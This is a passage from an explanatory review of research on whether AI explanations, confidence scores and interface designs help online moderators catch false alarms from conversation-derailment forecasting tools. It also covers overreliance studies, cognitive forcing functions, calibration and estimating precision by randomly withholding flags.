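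Kim and colleagues simulate only one reply ahead, because each further step multiplies the number of simulations. Ten calm simulated replies are therefore weak evidence about the comment after next. In the thread about God, the score fell with the next comment and rose again with the one after.

Simulated replies also attribute words to real people that they never wrote. If the tool shows a generated insult under Ben's name, the moderator may hold it against him. Kim and colleagues ask people to treat simulations as advice, since simulations reflect the biases of the model that wrote them. A tool could at least label the replies as generated and leave out the usernames.

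## Do explanations help people notice when the model is wrong?

Explanations have helped people catch a model's errors when the explanations made its answers quick to check. In most other experiments, they either had no effect or made people agree with the model more often, including when it was wrong. The experiments used single posts, reviews, factual claims and mazes. None tested explanations of derailment forecasts on moderators, so applying these results to flags on live discussions is an inference.

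### Working moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat each judge 2,400 English posts in three blocks of 800. In one block, the moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw the text of the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, coloured tags marked the relevant words and gave their role, such as the target of the attack or a dehumanising comparison. The order of the blocks varied between moderators.

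The researchers used explanatory tags made by people and planted mistakes in them. They didn't use a real tool's explanations because the best published model for producing such tags had an F1 score of about 53%, and with that many errors they couldn't have measured what good explanations do. Ten per cent of the posts broke no rule but came with an explanation marking them as violations. Another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. The researchers edited these explanations by hand so that the mistakes wouldn't be obvious. For example, one post repeats an insult against women and answers it with "Shut up". The original tags marked "Shut up" as a sign of disagreement, but the altered version left that tag out.

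The tags saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. The policy text saved no time. With tags, nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three were slower. The three slower moderators had all seen the tags in their first block, when they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts.

Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on the posts with planted mistakes. So the tags didn't help these moderators judge posts better, and the wrong tags didn't mislead them. The accuracy figures are rough, though. The researchers scored the moderators against crowdworkers' labels, so a moderator who correctly disagreed with the crowd was marked wrong. Each moderator also saw only 80 posts with each kind of mistake in a block, which is too few to reveal a small effect.

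The moderators probably resisted the wrong tags because they could judge the posts without help. When they had the policy text, 80% looked at it only when in doubt and 12% ignored it. Although 84% preferred the tags to the other two settings, the moderators said they still had to read the whole post for context. Calabrese and colleagues contrast their result with a 2023 experiment in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about a post. A moderator looking at a forecast may be more like the crowdworkers, because no one can know in advance how a discussion will end.

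If the 7.4% time saving carries over to forecasts at all, it would take only about 35 minutes off the almost eight hours needed to read the 363 flagged discussions in the earlier example.

### Crowdworkers and harder posts

Explanations have more room to help when people often get the answer wrong without them. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) gave 454 crowdworkers 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten contained a subtle prejudice and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The researchers looked for hard posts among those that a toxicity classifier had got wrong. One group of crowdworkers saw no explanations. The others saw either the name of the group that the post targeted, a short explanation written by GPT-3.5, or one written by the researchers. The short explanations said what the post implied, or why it was harmless despite its language.

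The human-written explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on the harmless ones that looked toxic. The paper reports that GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, but that figure may be too high. A separate breakdown gives 56.4% accuracy with GPT-3.5's explanations and 64.1% with the human-written ones. If the human-written ones added 7.2 points, people without explanations scored about 57%, so GPT-3.5's explanations added nothing.

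The likely reason is that GPT-3.5 explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly. Without explanations, 60.3% of the crowdworkers failed to flag a post that carried a stereotype about transgender people. With GPT-3.5's correct description of the stereotype, the share who flagged the post rose by 20.5 points. For another toxic post, which GPT-3.5 described as harmless, the share fell from 55.4% to 39.8%. The researchers picked these two posts as illustrations, but the results suggest that people followed the explanation whether it was right or wrong. A newer model would make fewer such mistakes. A forecasting tool would make the equivalent mistake if its summary described a worsening discussion as calm.

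The explanations also slowed people down. The median decision took 10.6 seconds without them and about 15 with them. Naming only the targeted group slowed people almost as much without making them more accurate, and 56% of the participants who saw only that name found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. A one-word reason beside a flag, such as "hostility", might likewise take moderators time to interpret without giving them anything to check.

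Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, came closer to testing whether people can spot false alarms. They showed 283 crowdworkers 12 tweets, which the crowdworkers knew a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate speech. The researchers had labelled only six of the tweets as hateful. One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlights from LIME, which removes random words and measures how the classifier's score changes. A third saw a slightly edited version of each tweet that the classifier would not have flagged. The researchers wrote these versions themselves because language models' versions distorted the tweets or strayed too far from them.

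People were 47.6% accurate with highlights and 46.5% accurate with edited versions. Accepting every flag would have given 50%, so neither kind of explanation enabled people to pick out the wrong flags. The paper reports no significant gain over having no explanation. It reports that highlights beat edited versions with an effect size of 0.34, but the effect calculated from the printed averages and spreads is about 0.1, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The task was also unusually hard because the researchers chose the tweets the classifier was least sure about.

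The highlights made the work less unpleasant. Negative feelings rose by 1.7 points over the session, compared with 3.4 without an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could look at the few worst words without reading the whole sentence. That helps someone who reads abuse all day, but it makes errors harder to catch, since the rest of the sentence is often what shows that a flag is wrong.

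### Real tags against random ones

An explanation might help regardless of its content, for example by making people slow down. Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Hate Explained* by including random explanations. They had 100 people from Clickworker, a crowdwork platform, each judge about 63 posts under seven settings. "Intent" tags marked a phrase and named what it did, such as threaten or belittle. "Group" tags marked mentions of social groups. The classifier alone got about 70% of the posts right.

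| Shown with the post | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 | 3.08 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 | 3.12 |

Only the intent tags made a large difference. With them, people outperformed the classifier by nine percentage points (12.9% in relative terms, the figure given in the abstract). With random intent tags, people were about as accurate as without tags, took 11 seconds longer and gave the tags low ratings, so they seem to have noticed that the tags made no sense.

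People did not notice when the confidence figure was made up, and they rated random numbers as highly as real ones. This matters for forecasts because a score is often all that a tool shows, and a moderator who sees 0.74 beside a discussion cannot tell that it should have been 0.30.

The 79% isn't proof that people were catching errors, because the paper doesn't separate the posts that the classifier got right from the ones it got wrong. An intent tag is also nearly a verdict, since labeling a phrase as a threat more or less calls the post hateful. When Carvallo and colleagues gave the same kind of tags to a classifier, its F1 score on this dataset rose from 72.9 to 79.1. The tags carried useful information, but people may have been repeating the tagger's judgment instead of forming their own. Random tags are also much easier to dismiss than a plausible wrong one.

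### Explanations and the evidence behind them

In fact-checking, as in moderation, people have little time and the answer is often disputed. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, asked 406 people, including crowdworkers and journalists, to judge news articles with the help of an AI system's truthfulness rating. One group saw only the rating, a second also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a written explanation. The researchers took the written explanations from human fact-checkers to simulate an ideal system.

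People found the system more useful and easier to understand with either kind of explanation. Median accuracy was highest with the written explanations, but results also varied more from person to person. According to the abstract, explanations "can even lead to overconfidence", but the results include no measure of it, so this experiment is weak evidence for that warning.

The study is better evidence that people want explanations. In their written comments, 20.3% of the participants who saw only the rating asked how the system had reached it, about twice the share in the other two groups. ConvoWizard's users also asked for reasons. But people can find an explanation useful without making better decisions because of it, so satisfaction surveys can't show whether moderators will catch more false alarms.

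Overreliance is the habit of accepting a model's suggestion when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it as a share:

overreliance = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

A tool can reduce the share of wrong suggestions that people accept to zero by being so annoying that they reject everything, so the share of correct suggestions they accept matters as well. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims, each with a true-or-false verdict from the language model Qwen2.5 and the model's certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, and they had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

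One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The researchers expected the uncertainty explanation to reduce overreliance.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts (overreliance) | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
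| Participants who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in acceptance are small enough to be due to chance. Explaining the uncertainty may have helped a little, but some participants found those explanations contradictory and confusing. The clear effect, shown in the last row, is that people given an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. One participant wrote that they could sometimes "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanations, but doing so required comparing the explanation with the evidence.

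Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. In earlier experiments that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links, and Warren and colleagues think the difference came from showing the evidence in the same window. Participants who trusted the system more also used the explanations more and the evidence less. For a moderator, the evidence is the discussion itself, so an explanation that replaces reading it could save time but leave the moderator less able to notice a false alarm.

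These acceptance rates can show roughly what overreliance would mean for forecasts. Of the 363 flags in the earlier example, 38 are right and 325 are wrong. A moderator who accepted 73.4% of the right flags and 35.7% of the wrong ones, the averages across all three groups, would act on 28 real cases and 116 false alarms. About 19% of those interventions would be justified, compared with 10% if the moderator acted on every flag. For half of them to be justified, the moderator would have to act on the same 28 real cases but accept only about 9% of the wrong flags. The acceptance rates come from people judging claims, not moderators judging discussions, so the real figures could be quite different.

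### Explanations that make people agree

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI was far better at the task than the people were. In one, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, still below the 87% the AI reached alone. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it raises their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when the AI is wrong.

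So they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or sentences.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights explaining the recommended answer were right 88%. Explanations gave no significant gain over confidence alone on the other two tasks either. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law questions it made them less accurate when the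 AI was wrong.

On the book reviews, by contrast, the same highlights raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for people to see. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes could have taught them to be sceptical. Moderators rarely get such feedback on forecasts.

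The law questions are the closest to a forecast with written reasons. The researchers wrote a short argument for each answer option, right or wrong, so a wrong recommendation came with about as good an argument as a right one. A language model that writes a reason after giving its score can likewise give a wrong flag about as good a reason as a right one, since it can usually find something in a tense discussion to support a flag.

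They also tried showing the case against the recommendation. In one version, the AI highlighted words supporting each answer when its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often, as the researchers had hoped, but their final answers were no more accurate. Someone who stops trusting a recommendation still has to work out the right answer. This is harder with forecasts, because a moderator who doubts a flag still doesn't know whether the discussion will stay civil.

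This experiment does not show that a forecasting tool needs only a score, because the researchers had corrected the AI's confidence figures to match how often it was right. Seven of its eight mistakes on the beer reviews fell in the half where its confidence was lower, so people could tell from the number alone where to be careful. A forecast score of 0.7 would mislead moderators if the actual risk were 11%.

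The student volunteers in Kim and colleagues' study came to match Gemma's accuracy while making different mistakes. This is some reason for optimism, because in that situation people and a model together can do better than either alone, if the people know when to overrule the model.

### When checking is cheap

People might accept wrong suggestions because explanations lull them into trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose a less gloomy account. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right, and they often decide that checking isn't worth it. In a simplified form, it pays to check a suggestion when

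p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong one and c is the effort of checking. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation does not reduce c, which on this account is why so many experiments found no benefit.

To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that helped them solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it named. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

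In the first study, highlighted paths made no notable difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), but reduced it in the 50 by 50 mazes, which are hard to solve by eye. Later studies varied how hard the explanation was to follow. For example, a path written out as "left, up, right" takes longer to check than a highlighted one. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

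If this carries over to forecasts, an explanation should help most with long discussions, where it replaces a lot of reading, and least with a four-comment exchange that a moderator can take in at a glance. But a maze has a definite answer, and the explanation contains the proof. Forecasts also differ in how often the tool is wrong. When nine flags in ten are false alarms, a moderator can be right 90% of the time by dismissing every flag unread, which takes even less effort than checking. Over time, moderators who notice this may stop looking and miss the 38 real cases. When a tool is rarely correct, its explanations have to make both real cases and false alarms easy to recognise.

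Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people and an AI do better together only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A highlighted path through a maze is easy to check in the same way, as is a quoted sentence from a trusted source that answers a factual question.

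Highlights on influential words show how the model reached its answer, but not whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld expect people to treat highlights that match what they already think as confirmation, and to tend to explain away those that don't. At best, a highlight shows that the model relied on something absurd, so the person can disregard the answer.

They support the claim by sorting 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either alone. In the other 24, no result showed a benefit that clearly came from the explanations. People and the AI did do better together in three of those, but they also did so without explanations. The 24 include an experiment on detecting toxic posts, with highlighted words as the explanation, which is the closest in the list to moderation.

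The pattern is striking, but the experiments were sorted after their results were known. It takes judgment to say that a written argument "enables verification" for a trivia question but not for a stock price, and a reader who already knows which experiments succeeded may be more inclined to count those as verifiable. Later results fit the pattern only partly. The intent tags in *Hate Explained* raised accuracy by 12 points, although a tag doesn't prove that a post is hateful. People in that experiment could still do some checking, by reading the marked phrase and deciding for themselves whether it was a threat.

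Fok and Weld also consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions. They have a point about single decisions, since a correct quotation is useful to a moderator even if the model never relied on it. But a moderator deciding whether to trust the tool next week needs to know what drives its scores.

### What a moderator can check in a forecast

In the invented discussion where Ana cites the council's visitor figures and Ben answers sarcastically, a tool might show several statements beside its flag, but a moderator can check only some of them.

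| Statement beside the flag | Can the moderator check it? |
|---|---|
| Ben accused the council of lying | Yes, by reading Ben's comment |
| Ben's comment raised the score the most | Not by reading, though whoever runs the tool can rescore the discussion without it |
| Three in ten discussions with this score derail here | Only from records of many past discussions |
| This discussion will derail | No |

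Only the first statement resembles the highlighted path in the maze. A moderator can check it by reading Ben's mild joke, without knowing how the model works.

This check can show that the reason for a flag is wrong, but not that the forecast is wrong. Fok and Weld note that a path through a wall shows that the AI's route is wrong but doesn't prove that the maze has no other route. Similarly, if the tool misread a joke, its reason for the flag is gone, but Ana and Ben may still not stay civil, because Ana may be furious about the joke. When most flags are false alarms, though, the lack of support is usually enough for a moderator to dismiss the flag.

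More seriously, an explanation can pass the check even when the forecast is wrong. In the exchange about memorising facts, which stayed civil, a moderator who checked the "non sequitur" quotation would find it accurate and might accept the flag more confidently. When a real argument cools down, checking quotations cannot reveal the false alarm, because the quoted words are in the conversation.

It is uncertain how many false alarms a check like this would catch. In the GitHub test by Imran and colleagues, it could have exposed the three false alarms that came from overstated summaries, but not the three in which the summary was accurate. The test had only eight false alarms, far too few for an estimate, but they suggest that checking the facts would catch some and miss many others.

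For the remaining false alarms, moderators have to judge for themselves whether people will calm down. An explanation could still help by showing them the right part of the discussion sooner. But in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, students forecast faster from summaries, though not more accurately. This is what we would expect from the verifiability argument, because a summary shortens the reading but gives people no way to check the outcome.

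Researchers could test without much difficulty whether explanations help moderators notice wrong flags. They could reuse the format of Kim and colleagues, in which people read a past discussion one comment at a time and the outcome is already on record. Moderators would see flags with either a score alone or a score and an explanation, and decide whether to step in. The test would need many more false alarms than real derailments, as in an ordinary community, and some explanations with planted mistakes, as in the Snapchat experiment. The researchers would then count how many false alarms and how many real derailments the moderators dismissed, and measure how long each decision took.

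## How should a tool be designed so that moderators catch its errors?

Moderators would probably catch more wrong flags if they read a discussion before seeing its score, and if the tool gave them reasons to doubt a flag as well as reasons to believe it. To find out whether this works, the people running the tool would have to hold back some flags at random and see what happens. Nobody has tested these designs on moderators using derailment forecasts. The evidence comes from people who read X-rays, judged mock trials or reported illegal posts with an AI's help. Designs that made them reject bad advice often made them reject some good advice too.

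### Before the moderator sees the score

A moderator who sees a score of 0.74 before reading the discussion will probably read it looking for a quarrel. The tool can avoid this by asking for the moderator's own view before showing the score, or by making the moderator wait to see the score. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before accepting a suggestion.

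*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the other three designs, which did about equally well.

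When the AI was wrong, people working without it chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% under the forcing designs and 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Across all the questions, accuracy was about the same under the forcing designs as when people saw the suggestion at once (57% against 56%), so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy where the AI was right. They would still be worth using in a forecasting tool, because wrong flags far outnumber right ones when few discussions derail.

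Experts behave similarly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 0.6, and about half of its flags were right. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with 65% of the flags, compared with 71% for the others. On the findings that experts rarely dispute, they were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%), though these small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

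Radiologists who judged first took no longer, with a median of 139 seconds per X-ray compared with 152. But they changed their minds on only 5% of the findings where the AI disagreed with them, so part of the protection came from ignoring the AI.

The flag itself also affected what radiologists reported. Those who saw the flags at once reported 48% of the findings with an AI confidence just above 0.6, but only 20% of those just below it. Among radiologists who judged before seeing the flags, the figures were 40% and 25%. A discussion that scores 0.66 is hardly riskier than one that scores 0.64, but with a threshold of 0.65 only the first gets a flag. A list ranked by score, like the one in the Wikipedia prototype, has no such cutoff.

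Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*) found the same effect of order in mock criminal cases. Wrong AI assessments lowered people's accuracy most when people saw them before giving their own verdicts. The paper also describes RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers all its ratings, including low-risk ones that may well be right, so it doesn't prove that officials accept most of the errors. Still, a prediction about people's behaviour with 18% precision is close to what a moderator would get from a derailment forecast.

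Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, which is also a forecast about behaviour. AI recommendations biased their judgments, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias.

Asking moderators to judge a discussion before they see its score has a further problem. A moderator who opens a flagged discussion already knows that the score was above the threshold, so hiding the exact number withholds little. The tool could mix in some discussions that it didn't flag, so that moderators can't be sure which kind they are reading. With one unflagged discussion for every five flags, a moderator working through the 363 flags in the earlier example would have about 73 extra discussions to read, which would add about an hour and a half to almost eight hours of reading.

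One simple option is a forced pause. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people solved multiple-choice problems with a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after each one. When their trust was above 8 out of 10, making them wait 10 seconds after the advice and asking them to consider it carefully reduced overreliance. When their trust was low, a 10-second message saying the AI was "thinking" didn't help.

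A 10-second pause on each of 363 flags adds up to about an hour, and a 30-second pause to about three. But the pause adds no time if the moderator spends it reading the discussion, which takes longer than 30 seconds anyway. So the tool could show the discussion at once and the score half a minute later. Moderators may still resent the delay. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports earlier findings that people often considered the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice.

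### Reasons for and against

Most tools that explain their output give one answer and justify it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with one that leaves the answer open. Its analysis covers 450 ordinary users in Germany, not moderators, who looked through a mock social media feed of 12 posts. Ten posts were harmless and two broke German criminal law. For each of those two, participants had to choose which legal provision it broke.

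A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Everyone with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people with balanced arguments chose the right provision, compared with 46.0% of people with a single suggestion. When the AI was right, 82.0% of people with balanced arguments and 86.7% of people with a single suggestion did so, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect depended on the kind of mistake. The table compares the odds of a right answer, which are the number of right answers for each wrong one. For example, 74% corresponds to odds of about 2.8 and 46% to about 0.85.

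| Mistake in the AI's advice | What the advice pointed to | Odds of a right answer with balanced arguments, relative to a single suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A similar provision, such as incitement instead of hate speech | About 11 times as high |
| Too broad | A related but wider provision | About 4 times as high |
| Irrelevant | A provision with no bearing on the post | About 0.8 times as high |

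The lower two figures come from multiplying the ratios that Sekwenz and colleagues report. They write that balanced arguments had an advantage with every kind of mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.8. Each group had only about 50 people for each kind of mistake, and the 11 could plausibly be anything from 4 to 28. The general pattern still makes sense, because people with a single suggestion already spotted most irrelevant advice, which left balanced arguments little to add. For forecasts, a near miss would be something like a heated argument that later cools, and moderators find these false alarms hardest to dismiss.

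It isn't clear that the balanced arguments helped people resist the wrong provision. In the balanced version, that provision came with stronger supporting arguments than the others, some of which had only placeholder text. People still resisted it, perhaps because the tool hadn't highlighted an answer. The accuracy tests also compared only the two groups with AI help, so they don't show whether balanced arguments lead to better accuracy than no AI help.

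When the AI was right, people took a median of 236 seconds per post with balanced arguments and 204 with a single suggestion. An extra 32 seconds on each of 363 flags adds up to more than three hours. Balanced arguments didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their reports or make people more lenient. When the advice was too broad, 91.7% of people with balanced arguments chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of people with a single suggestion, though this difference too could be chance.

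In the library discussion, a balanced flag might list both Ben's sarcastic answer to Ana's evidence and the reasons for doubt, which are that his remark reads as a joke and nobody has insulted anyone. The simulated replies in Kim and colleagues' system would fit this format, since some are calm and some tense. A tool could also show the reasons for doubt mainly to moderators who have accepted nearly every recent flag, which may be a sign of high trust. *Adjust for Trust* found that showing people with high trust one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Showing the reasons every time worked less well, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than when they saw none.

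A tool that lists only signs of trouble may also lead moderators to see faults that aren't there. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), one reviewer judged the same 60 AI-made video advertisements both with and without an AI's list of faults. The reviewer marked the product as wrong in 50% to 61% of scenes with the list and in 12% to 25% without it. These results don't show whether the additional faults were real. Across all reviews of these advertisements, including other people's, the median review took 4.1 minutes with the list and 2.9 without.

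The wording of a flag can also affect whether moderators follow a wrong one. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and asked whether to send medical help or the police. Some participants also saw advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men. When the model recommended calling the police, both clinicians and other participants became more likely to choose the police for those men, with odds about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high as for others. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, the bias in their decisions disappeared. Clinicians still followed the flags of an unbiased model to some extent. By analogy, "tension may be rising here" is safer than "step in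 now", especially if the forecasting model misreads some dialects.

### Showing doubt

A general warning that the tool makes mistakes is easy to add but has a weak effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted patterns by whether they had more dark or light cells, and the AI was wrong about one kind of pattern. On those patterns, people with AI made errors 32% of the time if they had read a warning and 35% if they hadn't, compared with 4% for people without AI. The warning helped more in a later phase, when the error rates were 15% with it and 24% without it.

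A confidence score for each case can work better. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Vague hedging seems less useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making people more accurate, so they presumably rejected good answers along with bad ones. Explaining the AI's uncertainty may add little once the score is shown. Sun reports a fact-checking experiment in which people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high, but an explanation of its uncertainty did not change their confidence.

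*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes showing a yellow marker only when the model is unsure, and measures doubt by entropy. For a yes-or-no forecast with probability p, this is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. The proposal to mark high-entropy forecasts assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated, and if they aren't, the marker could appear on the wrong discussions. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on the benchmark, where half of discussions derail, and then runs in a community where 5% do. A score of 0.5 there means a 5% risk, so the forecast is fairly certain but would still get the marker. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 × 0.05/0.95 = 1, or a 50% risk, which is the most uncertain a forecast can be, and it would get no marker.

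The tool has to correct its score for how often discussions derail in the community before it shows moderators how uncertain the forecast is. In a community where a raw score of 0.7 means that about one in nine similar discussions derails, the tool could display that rate.

The length of a model's reasoning may be another sign of doubt. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, had 1,854 people decide which of two invented posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy, and gave the same pairs to six reasoning models. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither had one, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. Across combinations of slurs, people's average times and the models' average reasoning lengths were closely correlated (0.85 to 0.93).

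For single decisions, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, so the length of a model's reasoning accounts for about 2% to 4% of the variation in how long a person takes. Reasoning length could help a team find kinds of discussion that deserve a second moderator, but it is a weak sign of whether a particular flag is wrong. Models made the same choice as the person 51% to 63% of the time on the fifth of pairs where they reasoned longest, and 75% to 95% of the time on the fifth where they reasoned least, compared with 50% by chance. Forecasting models like Gemma answer without reasoning, so a tool would need a separate model to produce this signal.

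Moderators also need a way to record that they can't tell yet, such as a button that brings the discussion back after the next comment, though they may not use it much. In an experiment with 831 people reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice reduced the share of answers where people withheld judgment by about 16 percentage points, even though it lowered their accuracy by about 18 points.

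### Thresholds that moderators can move

*Needling Through the Threads* (Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) presents Needle, a tool that charts Reddit discussions but doesn't forecast them. It shows how many comments arrive over time and how toxic they are, as scored from 0 to 1 by the classifier Perspective. An overview page compares all the posts in a community, and a second page shows the comments in one thread, with the toxic ones highlighted. Moderators can change the score above which a comment counts as toxic, and a histogram of scores across the community shows them whether a score such as 0.7 is unusual there.

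Ten Reddit moderators each tried the tool for about an hour, using two days of posts from a community they moderate. All of them thought it could help, and eight found the toxicity features useful. Most started with the default threshold of 0.2, sorted the posts by toxicity and looked for spikes, then adjusted the threshold once they saw which comments it picked out. They adjusted the threshold an average of 271 times per session, though this probably counts every small movement of a slider. One said that a change in the usual shape of the graph would be a sign to act, and another treated the toxicity value as a "second opinion" on comments they were unsure about.

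Six of the ten moderators said that community-specific language confuses the classifier. A moderator of a gaming community explained that phrases the classifier rates as toxic can be praise there, and a sports moderator pointed to emotional talk about matches. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because raising it hides some real abuse along with the misread praise. One moderator wanted to know which words had raised a score, and another wanted a model that knows the community's vocabulary and what its moderators usually remove. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the moderators made better or faster decisions.

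A threshold is harder to adjust for forecasts than for comments already posted. In Needle, a moderator can read a highlighted comment and see at once that the setting is too low. With a forecast, the comment that would show whether the setting is right hasn't been written yet. The tool could instead replay last month's finished discussions at each setting and show how many flags moderators would have received and how many of the flagged discussions went wrong.

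The display should show how a change in threshold affects missed derailments as well as false alarms. In the test by Kim and colleagues, raising Gemma's threshold reduced both recall and false alarms. If 5% of discussions derail, their figures would mean 72 fewer false alarms and about five more missed derailments per 1,000 discussions. A moderator who sees only a shorter queue won't notice the additional missed derailments.

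### After the moderator steps in

If a flagged discussion stays calm after a moderator steps in, the flag may have been a false alarm or the intervention may have worked. Benchmarks avoid this problem because they use old discussions in which nobody had seen the flags, but a live tool can't avoid it.

The people running the tool can separate its errors from the effect of moderators' responses by withholding some flags at random. When a score crosses the threshold, the software records the flag but doesn't show it to anyone in, say, one case in five. The withheld flags are on average like the others, so the share of them whose conversations derail gives an estimate of the tool's precision that is unaffected by moderators' responses.

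If 24 of 200 withheld flags derail, precision is 24/200, or 12%. The 95% interval for a share p from n cases is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 0.12 ± 0.045, or about 7.5% to 16.5%. That is accurate enough to tell moderators that roughly one flag in eight is right. At the benchmark's error rates, with one flag in five withheld, a community where 5% of discussions derail would need about 2,750 discussions to collect the 200 cases.

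Moderators can use the same records to test whether stepping in helps, but they need more data. Suppose they saw the other 800 flags, and 64 of those discussions (8%) derailed. The difference of four percentage points has a 95% interval of about −1 to +9, so it could be due to chance. To detect a difference that size reliably, they would need nearly 900 flags in each group.

If removed comments are the only record of attacks, withheld flags will look less accurate than they are, because moderators are less likely to notice an attack in a discussion they never opened. Someone who doesn't know which flags moderators saw should therefore read a sample of flagged discussions, both shown and withheld, after a fixed time, such as two weeks. Moderators may also find a withheld discussion on their own and step in. Those cases should stay in the count, though they make precision look a little lower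 than it would if nobody had intervened.

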